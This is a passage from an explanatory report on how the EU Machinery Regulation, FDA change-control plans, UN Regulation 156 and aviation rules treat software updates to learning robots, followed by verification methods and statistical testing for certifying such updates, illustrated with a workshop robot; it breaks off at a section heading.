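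The workshop robot's maker, however, builds the detector into its own machine. Part A has an entry for built-in learning systems, but Part B seems to have no equivalent for built-in detectors. On the narrow reading, the maker could therefore do its own assessment of the network, even though the same network might get an outside examination as a separate product.

The guide may eventually support one interpretation. In its April report, the Editorial Group noted a "wide variety of positions" on AI safety functions. IBF Solutions' *Guide to application of the Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a page from a vendor of CE-marking software, lists four chapters that the Commission's expert group endorsed on 5 November 2026. The chapter on AI safety functions is not among them, and its draft still lacked full approval within the Editorial Group. Even a finished guide would not bind a court, so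 a cautious maker who wants to sell in January has good reason to ask a notified body now.

### Limits and logs

Section 1.2.1 of Annex III restricts what a control system may do after sale, whether or not it learns. The maker must set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. After that, neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in ways that could lead to a hazardous situation, including during a learning phase. This requirement is demanding because it covers any change that could create a hazard, and a small change in a network's weights can have large effects. A robot may still learn, for example by updating its object list, if the maker can show that no entry it could write would endanger anyone.

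Machines with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy must tell operators what they are about to do. They must also not act beyond their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct them at all times so that they stay safe.

The section also requires two kinds of record. One is a log of interventions and of the safety software versions that anyone uploads after sale, which must be kept available for five years after the upload. The other applies to self-evolving machines, which must record data on how their software-based safety systems make safety-related decisions and keep it for one year. If an authority asks for records two years after a robot hits someone, the authority should be able to find out which version was running, but the data on that version's decisions may be gone. Both records exist only to demonstrate conformity when a national authority makes a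 reasoned request, so these provisions do not entitle an injured mechanic to see them.

Under section 1.1.9, the machine must also identify the software it needs to operate safely and keep that information easy to access at all times. A similar rule for cars would have helped the people in Austin trying to work out whether Waymo's fix had failed or hadn't yet been installed.

### The Digital Omnibus

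The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, has strict rules for "high-risk" systems, which include many safety components. Machinery used to be in Section A of an annex to the Act, which covers products that must meet the high-risk rules directly, as well as their own law. In July 2026, an amending law called the Digital Omnibus moved machinery to Section B, where only a few of the Act's provisions apply.

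The Commission must now write the missing requirements into Annex III of the machinery regulation. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, an unofficial page that reproduces the articles, gives 2 August 2028 as the deadline for the additions to apply. According to a summary from the Northern Ireland Assembly, the additions must reflect the AI Act's duties on risk management, data, technical documentation, quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting of serious incidents. Monitoring after sale matters most for updates, because it would require the maker to keep collecting evidence about how each version performs.

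One useful AI Act rule is missing from that list. Under Article 43 of the Act, the maker of a system that keeps learning can describe certain changes at the first assessment, and those changes do not later count as a substantial modification. This approves a range of changes in advance, much as the FDA does. The Omnibus doesn't require the Commission to carry the rule over. The Commission's new power covers Annex III, but Article 3 defines substantial modification, so the vague phrase about changes the maker foresaw or planned will probably stay as it is.

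The additions will also apply only to systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk. A safety component's classification depends on whether the product law requires a third-party assessment. If a frozen detector inside a robot is not self-evolving, it may not need assessment by a notified body or have to meet the new requirements.

The main argument for the move is that makers faced two assessments of the same part. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that a maker would otherwise have had to assess its safety component under the AI Act and then the complete machine, including that component, under machinery law. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus* (2026), a statement from a digital industry trade association, puts the saving for a typical small or medium-sized firm at up to €600,000 in the first year.

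Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects to a "two-year limbo" before the Commission's additions arrive. It warns that narrowing the definition of "safety component" any further could take systems such as AI-supported braking out of the high-risk class. It also argues that makers may rely on AI Act standards in the meantime, but that standards cannot create protections the law doesn't guarantee.

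The objection about standards is the strongest. Following an AI Act standard will give a maker a presumption that it meets Annex III, but Annex III doesn't yet contain the AI Act's requirements on data or monitoring, and following a standard is voluntary. The complaint that the move leaves workers waiting is weaker than it looks. They would have waited just as long without it, because the deadline matches the date when the AI Act's own high-risk rules for products start to apply. But they now depend on the Commission finishing on time, and on Parliament and the Council not objecting to what it writes.

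### Medical devices, road vehicles and aircraft

The FDA can approve changes in advance through a *predetermined change control plan*. Congress gave it explicit power to do this in December 2022. Under the FDA's December 2024 guidance on AI-enabled device software, a plan has three parts. First, the maker lists the specific modifications it intends to make. Second, it sets out a protocol covering the data, the retraining, the tests and their pass marks, and the delivery of the update. Third, it assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.

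If the workshop robot were a medical device, its plan might let the maker retrain the person detector on pictures of new work clothes. The maker could release each version only if the detector missed at most 1% of people in a fixed set of scenes and the laser scanner caught nearly all of those missed. Any other change, such as teaching the network to recognise forklifts, would fall outside the plan and might need a new application. The guidance covers changes that software makes automatically as well as those that engineers make by hand, so a device could in principle learn in operation, but the maker would have to specify the limits and tests before it learned anything.

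UN Regulation 156 combines approval of a road vehicle with approval of the manufacturer's process for updating its software. It dates from 2020 and applies in the EU, Japan and several other places, but not in the United States. An authority certifies the manufacturer's *software update management system* for up to three years. For each update, the manufacturer must determine whether it affects anything covered by the vehicle's type approval. If it does, the manufacturer must ask the authority whether the approval needs extending or replacing. An identification number links the software to the approval, so an inspector can check what a vehicle is running. If an update fails partway, the vehicle must restore the earlier software version or enter a safe state.

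This catches a manufacturer that sends out updates without knowing what they affect, but it would do less about a dependency that nobody suspects. If Waymo's cars had been under such a regime, the outcome would have depended on whether its engineers realized that a new way of predicting other road users could affect how the cars followed the rule about school buses.

Aviation authorities are the most reluctant to accept change in service. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's (EASA) 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers models that developers train beforehand and then freeze, and excludes learning in operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes "learned" systems, which are static, from "learning" systems, which change in use, and treats their assurance as separate problems. Both documents set a direction but are not binding law.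 The Digital Omnibus also amended seven articles of EU aviation law so that future rules on AI safety components must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account, but it left aviation's own approval system in place.

| Regime | What an outside body approves | Who first sorts the updates | Learning in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU machinery | A type, a single machine or a quality system, for certain categories only | The maker | Allowed within limits, with a notified body if it ensures a safety function |
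| FDA change plans | The device and the plan | The maker, using the plan | Possible if the plan describes it |
| UN Regulation 156 | The vehicle type and the update process | The manufacturer, using the certified process | No special route |
| Aviation | The design | The applicant, under the authority's rules for changes | Outside EASA's 2024 guidance |

In every row, the maker or applicant looks at the update first, so even the strictest authority mostly sees the changes that someone in the company has recognised as relevant.

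### Three updates to the workshop robot

Under the EU rules, a new map entry is usually the easiest of the three. Adding a shelf beside an existing lane creates no new hazard and needs no new approval. A new lane extends the space in which the robot moves, but the maker will normally have foreseen that owners add lanes, so this is not a substantial modification as long as the lane resembles the ones in the risk assessment. But if the maker assumed level floors and the new lane includes a ramp, a loaded robot might tip over. It would then need extra measures to keep it stable, and the change would fit the definition of a substantial modification almost word for word, making the owner the manufacturer under the rules.

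The law is least settled for the retrained person detector. This example assumes that the maker planned the retraining, built the detector into the robot and froze its weights before shipping. On Intertek's reading, the network is self-evolving and needed assessment by a notified body from the start. If the maker chose the type-examination route, the new version needs an addition to the certificate, because a change in how well the robot detects people may affect conformity. On the narrow reading, the maker can repeat its own assessment, update its files and ship. On both readings, the robot has to log the new version.

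It is also unclear how far the certificate rule applies to robots already in use. The rule concerns changes to the approved type, and a maker whose certificate lapses must stop putting that model on the market. A maker who has stopped selling the model but still sends new networks to robots in use could argue that it needs no addition to the certificate. An authority could answer that the maker is still changing a safety function that a notified body approved.

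Learning grasps in operation may not require a notified body. The robot is self-evolving on any reading, but Annex I covers only learning systems that ensure a safety function, and picking up bearings is not in itself a safety function. If a separate controller with fixed settings limits the gripper's force and the arm's speed, and these limits are enough to protect people whatever the network learns, the maker can treat the grasping network as outside the safety functions. The maker still has to show that nothing the robot learns could lead to a hazardous situation.

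Annex III also requires that nothing the machine holds should fall, and a robot that learns to hold castings more gently may eventually drop one on someone's foot. A cap on force would not prevent this, because the grip would be too weak. The maker would also need to set a minimum force for each part, taken from an object list that the robot cannot edit. If the maker instead relies on the learned network to judge how firmly to hold a casting over a mechanic's feet, the network is arguably ensuring a safety function after all, and a notified body has to examine it.

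## Proving that an update keeps a verified property

Suppose engineers have proved that version 12 of the workshop robot never drives faster than 1 metre per second, and the maker now wants to retrain the network that sets the speed. The engineers can prove the claim again for version 13, or they can work out in advance which changes cannot break it and allow only those. If they prove it again, they can accept any version that meets the requirement, but they need a new proof for every update. Restricting the changes takes more work at the start and less for each later update, but it also rules out some harmless updates.

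Either way, the engineers need a *property*, a requirement precise enough for a mathematical proof, such as "never exceeds 1 metre per second". Requirements like "recognises a person" are too imprecise, which limits how much of a robot these methods can cover.

Having to repeat evidence after an update is a problem outside robotics too. *In-Cell Learning* (2026), a preprint on language models that keep training after release, argues that the main drawback of such training is lost certification, not computing time, because benchmark reports, safety reviews and integration tests all refer to one particular set of stored numbers. The preprint proposes confining the training so that the released file never changes. Of the eight steps in its argument, one is a proof, six are measurements and one is still open.

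### Proving the property again

*Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2011; first published in a journal in 2000) works out how software agents could check themselves each time they change their own plans. The title refers to Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not harm a human. Gordon points out that this law is too general to check, so designers have to replace it with specific properties such as "never delete a user's file".

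In Gordon's scheme, a plan is a finite set of states with conditions for moving between them. Her running example has two rovers and a lander on another planet. One rover is always either collecting samples or delivering them to the second rover, which takes them to the lander. Before the mission, a program called a *model checker* searches every state that the combined plan can reach. It either confirms the property or produces a counterexample, a sequence of actions that violates the property. In the field, the agents make small changes to their plans, and one agent reruns the check after each change. If the check fails, the counterexample helps in choosing a different change or a repair, though the paper leaves repair to future research.

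The search can take too long for a machine that has to act. States multiply when robots work together. With ten states each, two robots have 100 combinations and six have a million. Gordon wrote algorithms that recheck only the parts a change could have affected, and in her tests one of them was up to half a billion times faster than a full check. That speedup applies to plans made of separate, named states. The workshop robot's task planner might be such a plan, with states such as "driving", "grasping" and "waiting", but its neural networks are not.

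Because a network has no list of states to search, a verifier divides the possible inputs into pieces and calculates upper and lower bounds on the output for each piece. If the bounds are too wide to show whether the requirement holds, it divides the piece again. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain or Weight Shift* (Wei and Liu, 2021) proposed rerunning such checks as a network changes and reusing work from the previous run. If the old version met the requirement by a wide margin on most pieces, a small change in the weights cannot eliminate that margin, and the verifier can concentrate on the remaining pieces. The verifier can reuse much less if the network is retrained from scratch.

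A verifier can also run out of time before it shows whether an update is safe. A robot that learns in operation then has to keep using its old weights while it waits for a result.

Explicit knowledge is much easier to verify. If the property is that every grip force in the object list lies between a minimum and a maximum, a short program can check forty new parts in a moment, and a maker would gain nothing from a more complex method.

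### Changes that need no new proof

Gordon also found that some kinds of alteration always preserve certain kinds of property, so they never need a check. For example, suppose the workshop robot's planner never moves the arm while the wheels are turning, and an engineer deletes one of the transitions in its plan. Every remaining sequence of actions was possible before the deletion, and none of those moved the arm while the wheels were turning, so the property still holds.

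The same deletion could break a property about what must eventually happen. If the deleted transition was the only way to reach "hand over the part", the robot will never deliver anything. A guarantee therefore has to specify both the change and the property. For combinations Gordon could not guarantee, her agents recheck the property instead.

Fulton and Platzer (2019) applied a related idea to machines that move through the physical world. In *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*, they start with equations that model how the machine and its surroundings behave, and a proof that certain control actions are safe if those equations are right. A *verification-preserving model update* turns the model and its proof into a new model with its own proof. Engineers prepare a family of such models before deployment. During operation, the robot discards models that its observations contradict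 and takes only actions that are safe under all the remaining models.

For example, the workshop robot might brake at 2 metres per second squared on a dry floor and at 1 on a wet one. Its stopping distance is v²/(2a), where v is its speed and a is its deceleration, so at 1 metre per second it needs 25 centimetres on the dry floor and 50 on the wet one. While both models remain possible, it has to leave 50 centimetres to stop. Once it has braked from that speed and stopped within 25 centimetres, it can discard the wet-floor model and pass closer to the shelves.

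The maker can freely retrain the action policy, because the proof restricts the robot's actions, not its weights. But the family of models must include one that matches reality. If someone spills oil and the robot can only brake at 0.5 m/s², it needs a full metre to stop. A robot that discarded its wet-floor model in the morning also lacks a matching model if a cleaner mops in the afternoon. The equations use a few quantities, such as position and speed, and assume that the robot knows where the people are.

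Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker (2026), in *SafeAdapt*, object to methods that override unsafe actions while the robot runs. Retraining may have erased the policy's safe behavior, and the override can hide this. An override that works protects a mechanic standing nearby as well as a safe policy would. The objection matters more to the maker, whose robot may keep stopping for no obvious reason and who has no other safeguard if the override fails.

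### A safe region for the weights

The alternative is to restrict the weights themselves. The workshop robot's speed controller could be as simple as

y = wx + b

where x is the clear distance ahead, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and y is the speed in metres per second. The requirement is that y never exceeds 1. At present w = 0.6 and b = 0.2, so the robot is fastest when x = 1, at 0.8 metres per second.

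If w and b can each change by up to 0.1 in either direction, the fastest combination is w = 0.7 and b = 0.3. That gives exactly 1, so this one calculation shows that every controller in the range is safe. If retraining then produces w = 0.75 and b = 0.15, the maker reduces w to 0.7 and leaves b unchanged. The installed controller reaches at most 0.85 and needs no new proof.

However, the original proposal was also safe, since 0.75 + 0.15 = 0.90, and a fresh proof would have succeeded. The method rejected it because a box with upright sides can touch the sloping line w + b = 1 only at a corner, so the box leaves out some of the safe controllers below that line. A different box would have included the proposal. If w may move by 0.15 and b by only 0.05, the fastest combination is 0.75 + 0.25 = 1, and the proposal lies just inside. But this second box has an area of 0.03, against 0.04 for the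 first, so a method that looks for the largest box will choose the first.

In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) do this for neural networks. They call the region a *locally invariant domain*. Their method has four main steps.

1. Engineers choose a score for each example, such as whether the network classified it correctly, and set a limit on the average.
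2. They give each weight an interval around its current value. For any example, a technique called *interval bound propagation* carries these intervals through the network layer by layer, producing a range for each output.
3. An optimiser widens the intervals as far as it can without breaking the limit in the worst case. For a classifier, the worst case takes the lowest possible score for the right answer and the highest possible scores for all the wrong ones.
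4. During later training, a program moves any weight that leaves its interval back to the nearest end. This is called *projection*.

The optimiser needs a score that changes smoothly, so it uses a softened version of accuracy. A final check then measures the finished region against the real requirement. The guarantee doesn't depend on the new data or the training algorithm, so it would hold even if someone mislabelled all the new pictures. The network might then learn nothing useful, but its performance on the old task could not fall below the limit.

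Computing interval bounds takes at most about four times as much computation as running the network normally, but the bounds are too wide because the method ignores that two quantities may depend on the same weight. Suppose part of a network calculates wx − wx, which is always zero. If w lies between 0.5 and 0.7 and x is 1, each term lies between 0.5 and 0.7, so the method allows for any result from −0.2 to 0.2. These errors build up through the layers. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues say that in a deep enough network the early layers may be effectively frozen, with only the last ones able to learn.

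The guarantee also rests on a finite sample of examples, and has to allow for bad luck in drawing it. For scores between 0 and 1, the paper requires the worst average on N random examples to be at most

δ − √(ln(1/β) / 2N)

where δ is the real limit and β is the accepted chance of being wrong. To guarantee a miss rate of 1% with 99% confidence, the maker would need 23,026 pictures of people even if no network in the region missed any of them. That is partly the fault of an all-purpose formula. A bound designed for rare errors would need about 460 pictures without a miss.

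### What the benchmarks show

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on image and text classification, not on robots. In one test, Split-MNIST, a small network with two convolutional layers and one dense layer learned handwritten digits in five tasks of two digits each. In the hardest version, it had to tell apart all the digits it had seen so far without knowing which task an image came from. Over 100 runs of this version, the method was competitive with established ways of reducing catastrophic forgetting. It also guaranteed a minimum accuracy, which most of those methods don't.

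The researchers let much less of the larger systems change. For Split-CIFAR10, which uses colour photographs of animals and vehicles, they updated only the classifier at the end of an 18-layer network. For hate speech, they trained a single layer on top of text representations from five commercial and open models, then adapted it to five further datasets. Accuracy on the new data was sometimes slightly lower than with unrestricted training. The large models themselves stayed frozen, so these results don't show that anyone can certify changes throughout a large network. The method might let the workshop robot's maker retrain the last layer of its perception network for new packaging, as long as the earlier layers already pick out the features that layer needs.

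The largest region was not the best one for learning. The optimiser tended to widen the intervals of weights that hardly affect the output, and left almost no room for the weights that the next task needed. In a two-task digit experiment, the network trained with the plain method got 20% of the new digits right. Freezing the 5% of weights that mattered most to the old task raised this to 39%. Using a few examples from the future task to choose which weights to leave free, and freezing the other 82.5%, raised it to 73%, although accuracy varied a lot between runs.

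A maker therefore does much better if it knows roughly what it will want to teach the robot later. This fits the FDA's predetermined change control plans, which Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues cite as a possible use. The maker could describe the expected change and submit a region in which every version meets the pass mark on the old task. The maker would still need separate evidence about the new task.

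Computing time was manageable at this scale. Training on two digit tasks took 43 seconds on average, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training. Finding the region took 13 of those 43 seconds. InterContiNet, an earlier method with similar guarantees, took 70 seconds.

### Several updates in a row

*Certified continual learning* applies the same idea to a series of updates. After each task, the method finds a region that preserves the new ability and keeps only its overlap with the earlier regions. Every later version must stay in that overlap.

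The overlap can shrink quickly. Suppose the speed controller now has w = 0.7 and b = 0.15, and the owner adds a requirement that it reach at least 0.75 metres per second in a clear lane. If each number may move by up to 0.05 in either direction, the slowest combination is 0.65 + 0.10 = 0.75, so every setting in that box meets the new requirement. The box overlaps the original one from 0.65 to 0.70 for w and from 0.10 to 0.20 for b. The overlap has an area of 0.005, an eighth of the original box. After a few more requirements, the controller may have almost no room left to learn, and if the overlap is empty, the process has to stop.

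Recalculating the region around the current weights can allow updates that the old region excluded. Under the original speed limit alone, a controller at w = 0.7 and b = 0.15 has a margin of 0.15, so each number may move by 0.075. The new box reaches w = 0.775 and contains the proposal of w = 0.75 and b = 0.15, which was outside the first box. The robot can therefore get there in two steps, but someone has to do a new calculation before the second.

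For a network, that calculation needs examples from the old tasks. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tried keeping 1,000, 5,000 or 15,000 of them. With 15,000, their method beat A-GEM, an established method that also keeps old examples, on the hardest version of the digit test. A maker that has deleted its old training pictures can still project updates into the region it has already calculated, but it cannot recalculate that region.

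### Safe regions for a policy that acts

Anisimov and colleagues extended the method from classifiers to policies, which choose actions. One of their tests is Frozen Lake, a small simulated grid in which an agent must reach a goal without stepping into a hole. The agent trains on one lake, then retrains on another with the holes in different places. The property to preserve is that the agent would never step into a hole on the first lake.

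The policy gives each of the four possible moves a probability, and the agent takes the most likely one. Suppose a square has three safe moves and one that leads into a hole. If the safe moves have a combined probability above three quarters, at least one of them must have more than a quarter. The unsafe move has less than a quarter, so the agent won't choose it. In general, M safe moves need a combined probability above M/(1 + M). The method finds a box of weights in which this holds for every square next to a hole, and projects each training step into that box.

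On a four-by-four lake, the agent retrained without restrictions chose a safe move in 88% of the dangerous squares, but only 10% of its trips across the old lake avoided every hole. A common method that penalises changes to important weights raised these figures to 94% and 60%. Retraining within the safe region raised both to 100%. All three agents learned to cross the new lake every time. On larger lakes, up to eight by eight, the agent retrained within the safe region kept both figures at 100% but did somewhat worse on the new task.

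An update can preserve a safety property and still make the robot worse at its job. In a second test, the agent had to collect apples and avoid poisoned ones. After retraining within the safe region, it still avoided the poison on the old task, but its average score there fell from 1.96 to 0.91, the same as after unrestricted retraining. For the workshop robot, a region that preserves "never drop a casting on anyone" could contain versions that no longer pick up castings. To rule those out, the maker would also have to certify the success rate, and each added property shrinks the region available for retraining.

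The proof assumes a finite list of situations and actions, with a label for every action that could lead directly to danger. The programmers can generate the labels for a grid using a simple rule about adjacent holes. A gripper moves continuously and gets its information from camera images, so nobody can list all its situations. The guarantee also covers only the old lake, so the agent could still step into a hole on the new one.

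### Reusing a proof when part of the floor changes

Sometimes the robot stays the same and part of its surroundings changes. In *VeRecycle*, Lutz, Spaan and Lukina (2025) consider a robot that drives through a warehouse with slippery floors. Engineers have shown that it has a probability of at least 0.88 of getting from the centre of room 4 to the centre of room 5 without hitting a wall. Then an obstacle appears in room 2, and the engineers treat the whole room as unsafe. VeRecycle calculates how much of the old guarantee still holds, without retraining anything or knowing what the obstacle does.

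The original proof uses a *certificate*, a function C that gives every position a nonnegative number. C must be at most 1 where the robot starts and at least 1/(1 − p) at the walls, where p is the guaranteed probability. For p = 0.88, C must be at least 8.33 at the walls. C must also fall on average with each step until the robot reaches its target or a position with a value that high. These conditions keep the robot from hitting the walls on more than 12% of trips. If more than 12% reached a value of 8.33, those trips alone would bring the average of C above 1, but the average starts at 1 or less and cannot rise.

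The condition about falling may no longer hold in the changed area, because nobody knows how the robot will move there. VeRecycle therefore treats every trip that enters the area as a possible failure. If m is the lowest value of C anywhere in the area, at most 1/m of trips can enter it. The new guarantee is

p′ = min(p, 1 − 1/m)

In the warehouse, the guarantee drops from 0.88 to 0.70, which means m was about 3.3 in room 2. If m is less than 1, the old certificate guarantees nothing. Lutz and colleagues prove that the same certificate cannot give a higher guarantee without more information about the change.

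The tests of VeRecycle used a simulation with nine rooms and combined nine trips with seven possible locations for the change. Building a new certificate from scratch took 919 seconds on average, and VeRecycle needed roughly a thousandth of the computation. VeRecycle also gave higher guarantees on average than building from scratch, because the search for a new certificate often ended with a poor one. Retraining from the old certificate gave somewhat higher guarantees than VeRecycle, but it took about a tenth as long as building from scratch, which is far longer than VeRecycle took.

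The method is most useful when the robot can choose another route. After a spill in room 2, the guarantee for the original route from room 0 to room 8 fell to zero. The program updated the guarantee for each leg, searched for the best combination, and found another route with a guarantee of at least 0.33. Across all seven locations, the average was 0.38, compared with 0.42 for retraining from the old certificates and 0.20 for starting from scratch. When the change was next to the destination, the guarantee was only 0.24 with VeRecycle and 0.40 with retraining. These are minimums, and the robot may do much better, but few workshop owners would accept a guarantee that only one delivery in three will arrive.

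Someone must also know where the change is, so the guarantee doesn't cover an unreported spill. The same reasoning should cover a software update that changes how the robot drives only in the north aisle, because the affected area is known. A retrained driving network may behave differently everywhere, including at the starting point, and the guarantee then disappears because C is at most 1 there. The proof also assumes that the simulated robot's state, which is just two coordinates, is correct. A workshop robot has to estimate its position from sensors, and an update to its map or perception network can change that estimate.

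### Requirements that have no formula

Nobody can write down which arrangements of pixels show a person, who may be crouching behind a trolley, wearing a welding mask, or visible only from the knees down. If engineers had a formula for this, they could program it instead of training a network.

One way round the problem is to start the proof after perception. For example, engineers can prove that whenever the perception network reports a person within two metres, the robot slows to 0.3 metres per second. They can keep this proof valid through many updates to the speed controller, but the proof offers no protection if a retrained network labels a mechanic with a trolley as "trolley".

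The maker can also use a sample of labelled pictures in place of a formula, as Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues do. Updates within the region then preserve average accuracy on pictures like those in the sample. If the sample contains no children, the guarantee doesn't cover the Friday school groups. Because the guarantee applies to average accuracy, the robot may still start to miss crouching mechanics after an update.

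The maker could set separate limits for crouching people, children and people in masks, and keep the network within the region that satisfies all of them. This would be a real improvement, but somebody has to think of each group and collect enough pictures of it, and each added limit shrinks the region. A mechanic carrying a sheet of plywood in front of him may belong to none of the groups, so the maker has to test whether the new version still detects him.

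## Testing an update, releasing it in stages and monitoring it

Testing has to cover what proofs leave out, such as the mechanic behind the sheet of plywood. Suppose the maker has retrained the workshop robot's perception network and wants to replace version 12 with version 13. The maker's engineers need to find out what else the new network affects, compare the two versions, run enough trials, and try the new version on a few robots before sending it to the rest. They then need to keep monitoring the robots at work.

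### What depends on the changed part

The work starts with a list of everything that uses the network's output, or whose evidence assumed something about it.

| What depends on the network | What it assumes | How to recheck it |
|---|---|---|
| The speed rule near people | The label "person" covers everyone the robot may meet | Count the labels that the new network gives to a fixed set of pictures of people |
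| The runtime monitor | Hazards score as high as before | Replay recorded hazards and measure the miss rate at the existing threshold |
| The proof about braking | A report of a person arrives within 0.2 seconds | Time the new network on the robot's own computer |
| The claim that camera and laser scanner rarely miss the same person | Their misses are independent | Count the people whom both miss |
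| The note "ask a mechanic to pick this one" | The robot still can't pick up the part | Try the part again |

Engineers should make each entry when they build the dependent part, because whoever sets the monitor's threshold knows at that point which network produced the scores, and probably nobody will know two years later.

In *Know Your Body*, Lou, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built this kind of bookkeeping into a robot. Their system, KnowBody, lets a general vision-language model (a network that reads images and text) control a robot arm without retraining. The robot keeps explicit estimates of its own body, such as where its fingertips are relative to its wrist. It also keeps rules learned from experience, each with a list of the body estimates it relies on. When an estimate changes, the program withholds every rule with that estimate on its list.

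For example, a rule might predict that a part will stay still if the gripper stops more than 8 millimetres away. If new measurements show that the fingertips are 5 millimetres longer than the robot assumed, every actual gap was 5 millimetres smaller than recorded, and the same recordings support a limit of 3 millimetres. KnowBody recalculates the gaps from the original recordings, refits the limit, and tests the revised rule on new attempts before using it again. It decides in advance which attempts will count as tests and includes interrupted ones, so a later success can't replace an unfavourable result. If the recordings are too poor to recalculate the gaps, the rule stays out of use.

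When a camera is knocked, however, the old estimate was right for the earlier recordings, so KnowBody starts a new configuration and leaves those recordings unchanged.

On four tasks with a real arm, including writing a digit and pouring water, KnowBody completed 12 of 16 trials, compared with 4 of 16 for the same model running in ordinary agent software. But Lou and colleagues had switched off lasting updates for those trials, so they didn't test the rechecking of rules. In separate runs with updates on, the model needed 29% to 53% fewer decisions for its fifth success on a task than for its first. These experiments didn't include a robot that kept its old rules without rechecking them, so nobody has yet measured how much rechecking helps.

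KnowBody also has an easier job than most makers, because its program calculates each rule from named estimates, so the rule's dependencies are already known. A list of dependencies would have revealed Waymo's school-bus defect only if somebody had recorded that the feature for priority vehicles used the predictions that changed. A maker therefore has to test the whole robot as well as the parts on the list.

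### Both versions on the same cases

The most informative test runs the old and updated versions on the same cases. Suppose the maker has 1,000 cases, some recorded and some staged in a test workshop.

| | Version 13 succeeds | Version 13 fails |
|---|---|---|
| Version 12 succeeds | 930 | 10 |
| Version 12 fails | 30 | 30 |

The success rate rises from 94% to 96% because version 13 solves 30 cases that version 12 failed and fails 10 that version 12 solved. Those 10 new failures are *regressions*. If the maker had tested each version on a different set of cases, it would have seen the two-point gain but could not have found the regressions.

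Pairing the cases also makes a real difference between the versions easier to detect. *RoboDx* (2026), a study of AI models that repair faults in robot software, compares those models with the exact McNemar test, which uses only the cases where the two results differ. In this example, there are 40 such cases. If the versions were equally good, each of these cases would be equally likely to favor either one, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would happen about 0.2% of the time. Treating the two success rates as results from separate sets of cases would give a probability of about 4%, which is much weaker evidence.

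So version 13 is almost certainly better overall on cases like these, but whether to ship it also depends on which ten cases got worse. The maker may accept the regressions if they are washers that the robot now drops on the bench, but not if they all involve mechanics crouching behind trolleys. Engineers should agree before the test which cases must never get worse, because once they see the results they will be tempted to accept the regressions.

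Some of the ten may not be real regressions. *RoboDx* ran 2,959 regression tests five times each on the same software, and 31 gave inconsistent results. The load on the test computer can also affect results. Of 21 repairs that failed regression tests on a shared machine and were rerun under a lighter load, 19 passed. The maker should therefore repeat each of the ten cases several times with both versions. Repeating only the failures, and stopping once they pass, would be worse than not repeating them. If both versions fail a case in one run out of five, version 13 has not made that case worse, although the maker has found a defect in both.

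A program can also pass a test only narrowly. *MARGIN* (2026) examined 72 programs for controlling robots that had passed every test during development. On new cases, the programs with the narrowest margins in development failed 4.00% of the time and the others 1.35%. The difference is uncertain, since the true ratio of the two rates could be anywhere from about 1 to nearly 8. Still, recording how far from a person the robot stopped, as well as whether it stopped in time, takes little effort.

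Success rates can hide other changes too. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical robot whose camera receives new firmware. The robot still succeeds at 96% of its tasks, but its 99th-percentile delay, which only the slowest 1% of responses exceed, rises from 72 to 128 milliseconds, above the limit of 100. If the workshop robot had these delays and made ten decisions a second, it would exceed the limit at least once every ten seconds on average. At 1.5 metres per second, it would travel about 8 centimetres in the extra 56 milliseconds. The robot would rarely fail a task because of that, but it could run over somebody's foot. The maker has to list such limits and test each one separately.

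### How many trials are enough

A thousand cases can reveal common regressions but say little about rare failures. If a robot's true failure rate is p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 trials without a failure, the maker can therefore claim a failure rate of at most about 3 in 1,000. To claim at most 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 trials without a failure, which take 25 hours on 20 robots at one minute per trial. A maker that releases a new version every night would have to replace each version before it finished testing it.

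One minute is a fair guess for a simple task. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) measured 50 to 57 seconds of robot time per success, including failed attempts, in an experiment where a robot practised without a person resetting the scene each time. People also spent 2.3 to 10.4 seconds helping per success, depending on the robot's rule for retrying. Even at 2.3 seconds, 30,000 trials would need about 19 hours of human help.

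The 25 hours are also enough only if the robot never fails. If it fails once, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, and the maker needs about 47,000 trials, or 40 hours, to make the same claim. The trials also have to be independent and typical of real work. Picking up one bearing from one bench 30,000 times shows only that the robot can pick up that bearing. Testing also wears out the equipment, as *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026) points out, so the gripper may have changed slightly by the last trial.

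A maker can save time by running thousands of simulated robots at once, but 30,000 simulated trials without a failure only put an upper bound on the failure rate in simulation. Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Improves the Robot?*, note that physics simulators reproduce contact and motion only approximately. Simulation can cover most of the testing for a new route planner, because collisions depend on geometry. It gives much weaker evidence about whether an oily casting will slip out of a robot's fingers. For either kind of update, engineers can use simulated failures to choose which cases to try first on a real robot.

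Old records can save more, if the update leaves most of the robot's behaviour exactly as it was. Suppose long use has shown that version 12 fails in at most 0.5 of every 10,000 jobs. The maker replays recorded jobs through version 13 and finds that it makes the same decisions throughout in 98% of them. Version 12's record still applies to those. To keep the total at or below 1 in 10,000, the other 2% may add at most another 0.5 in 10,000, so version 13 may fail in at most 1 in 400 of the changed jobs:

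0.00005 / 0.02 = 0.0025

By the 3/n rule, that takes 1,200 trials without a failure, drawn from the jobs where the decisions differ. Twenty robots can finish them in one hour instead of 25 hours.

This shortcut relies on version 12's bound, which took 60,000 jobs without a failure to establish. It also lowers the overall confidence, because two claims that each hold with 95% confidence hold together with only about 90%. A job counts as unchanged only if the updated robot makes exactly the same decisions as before. A new rule for choosing between two shelves may leave most jobs unchanged, but a retrained policy will move the arm a little differently almost every time. The maker then has hardly any unchanged jobs and again needs 30,000 trials, or has to make a more modest claim.

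### A few robots first

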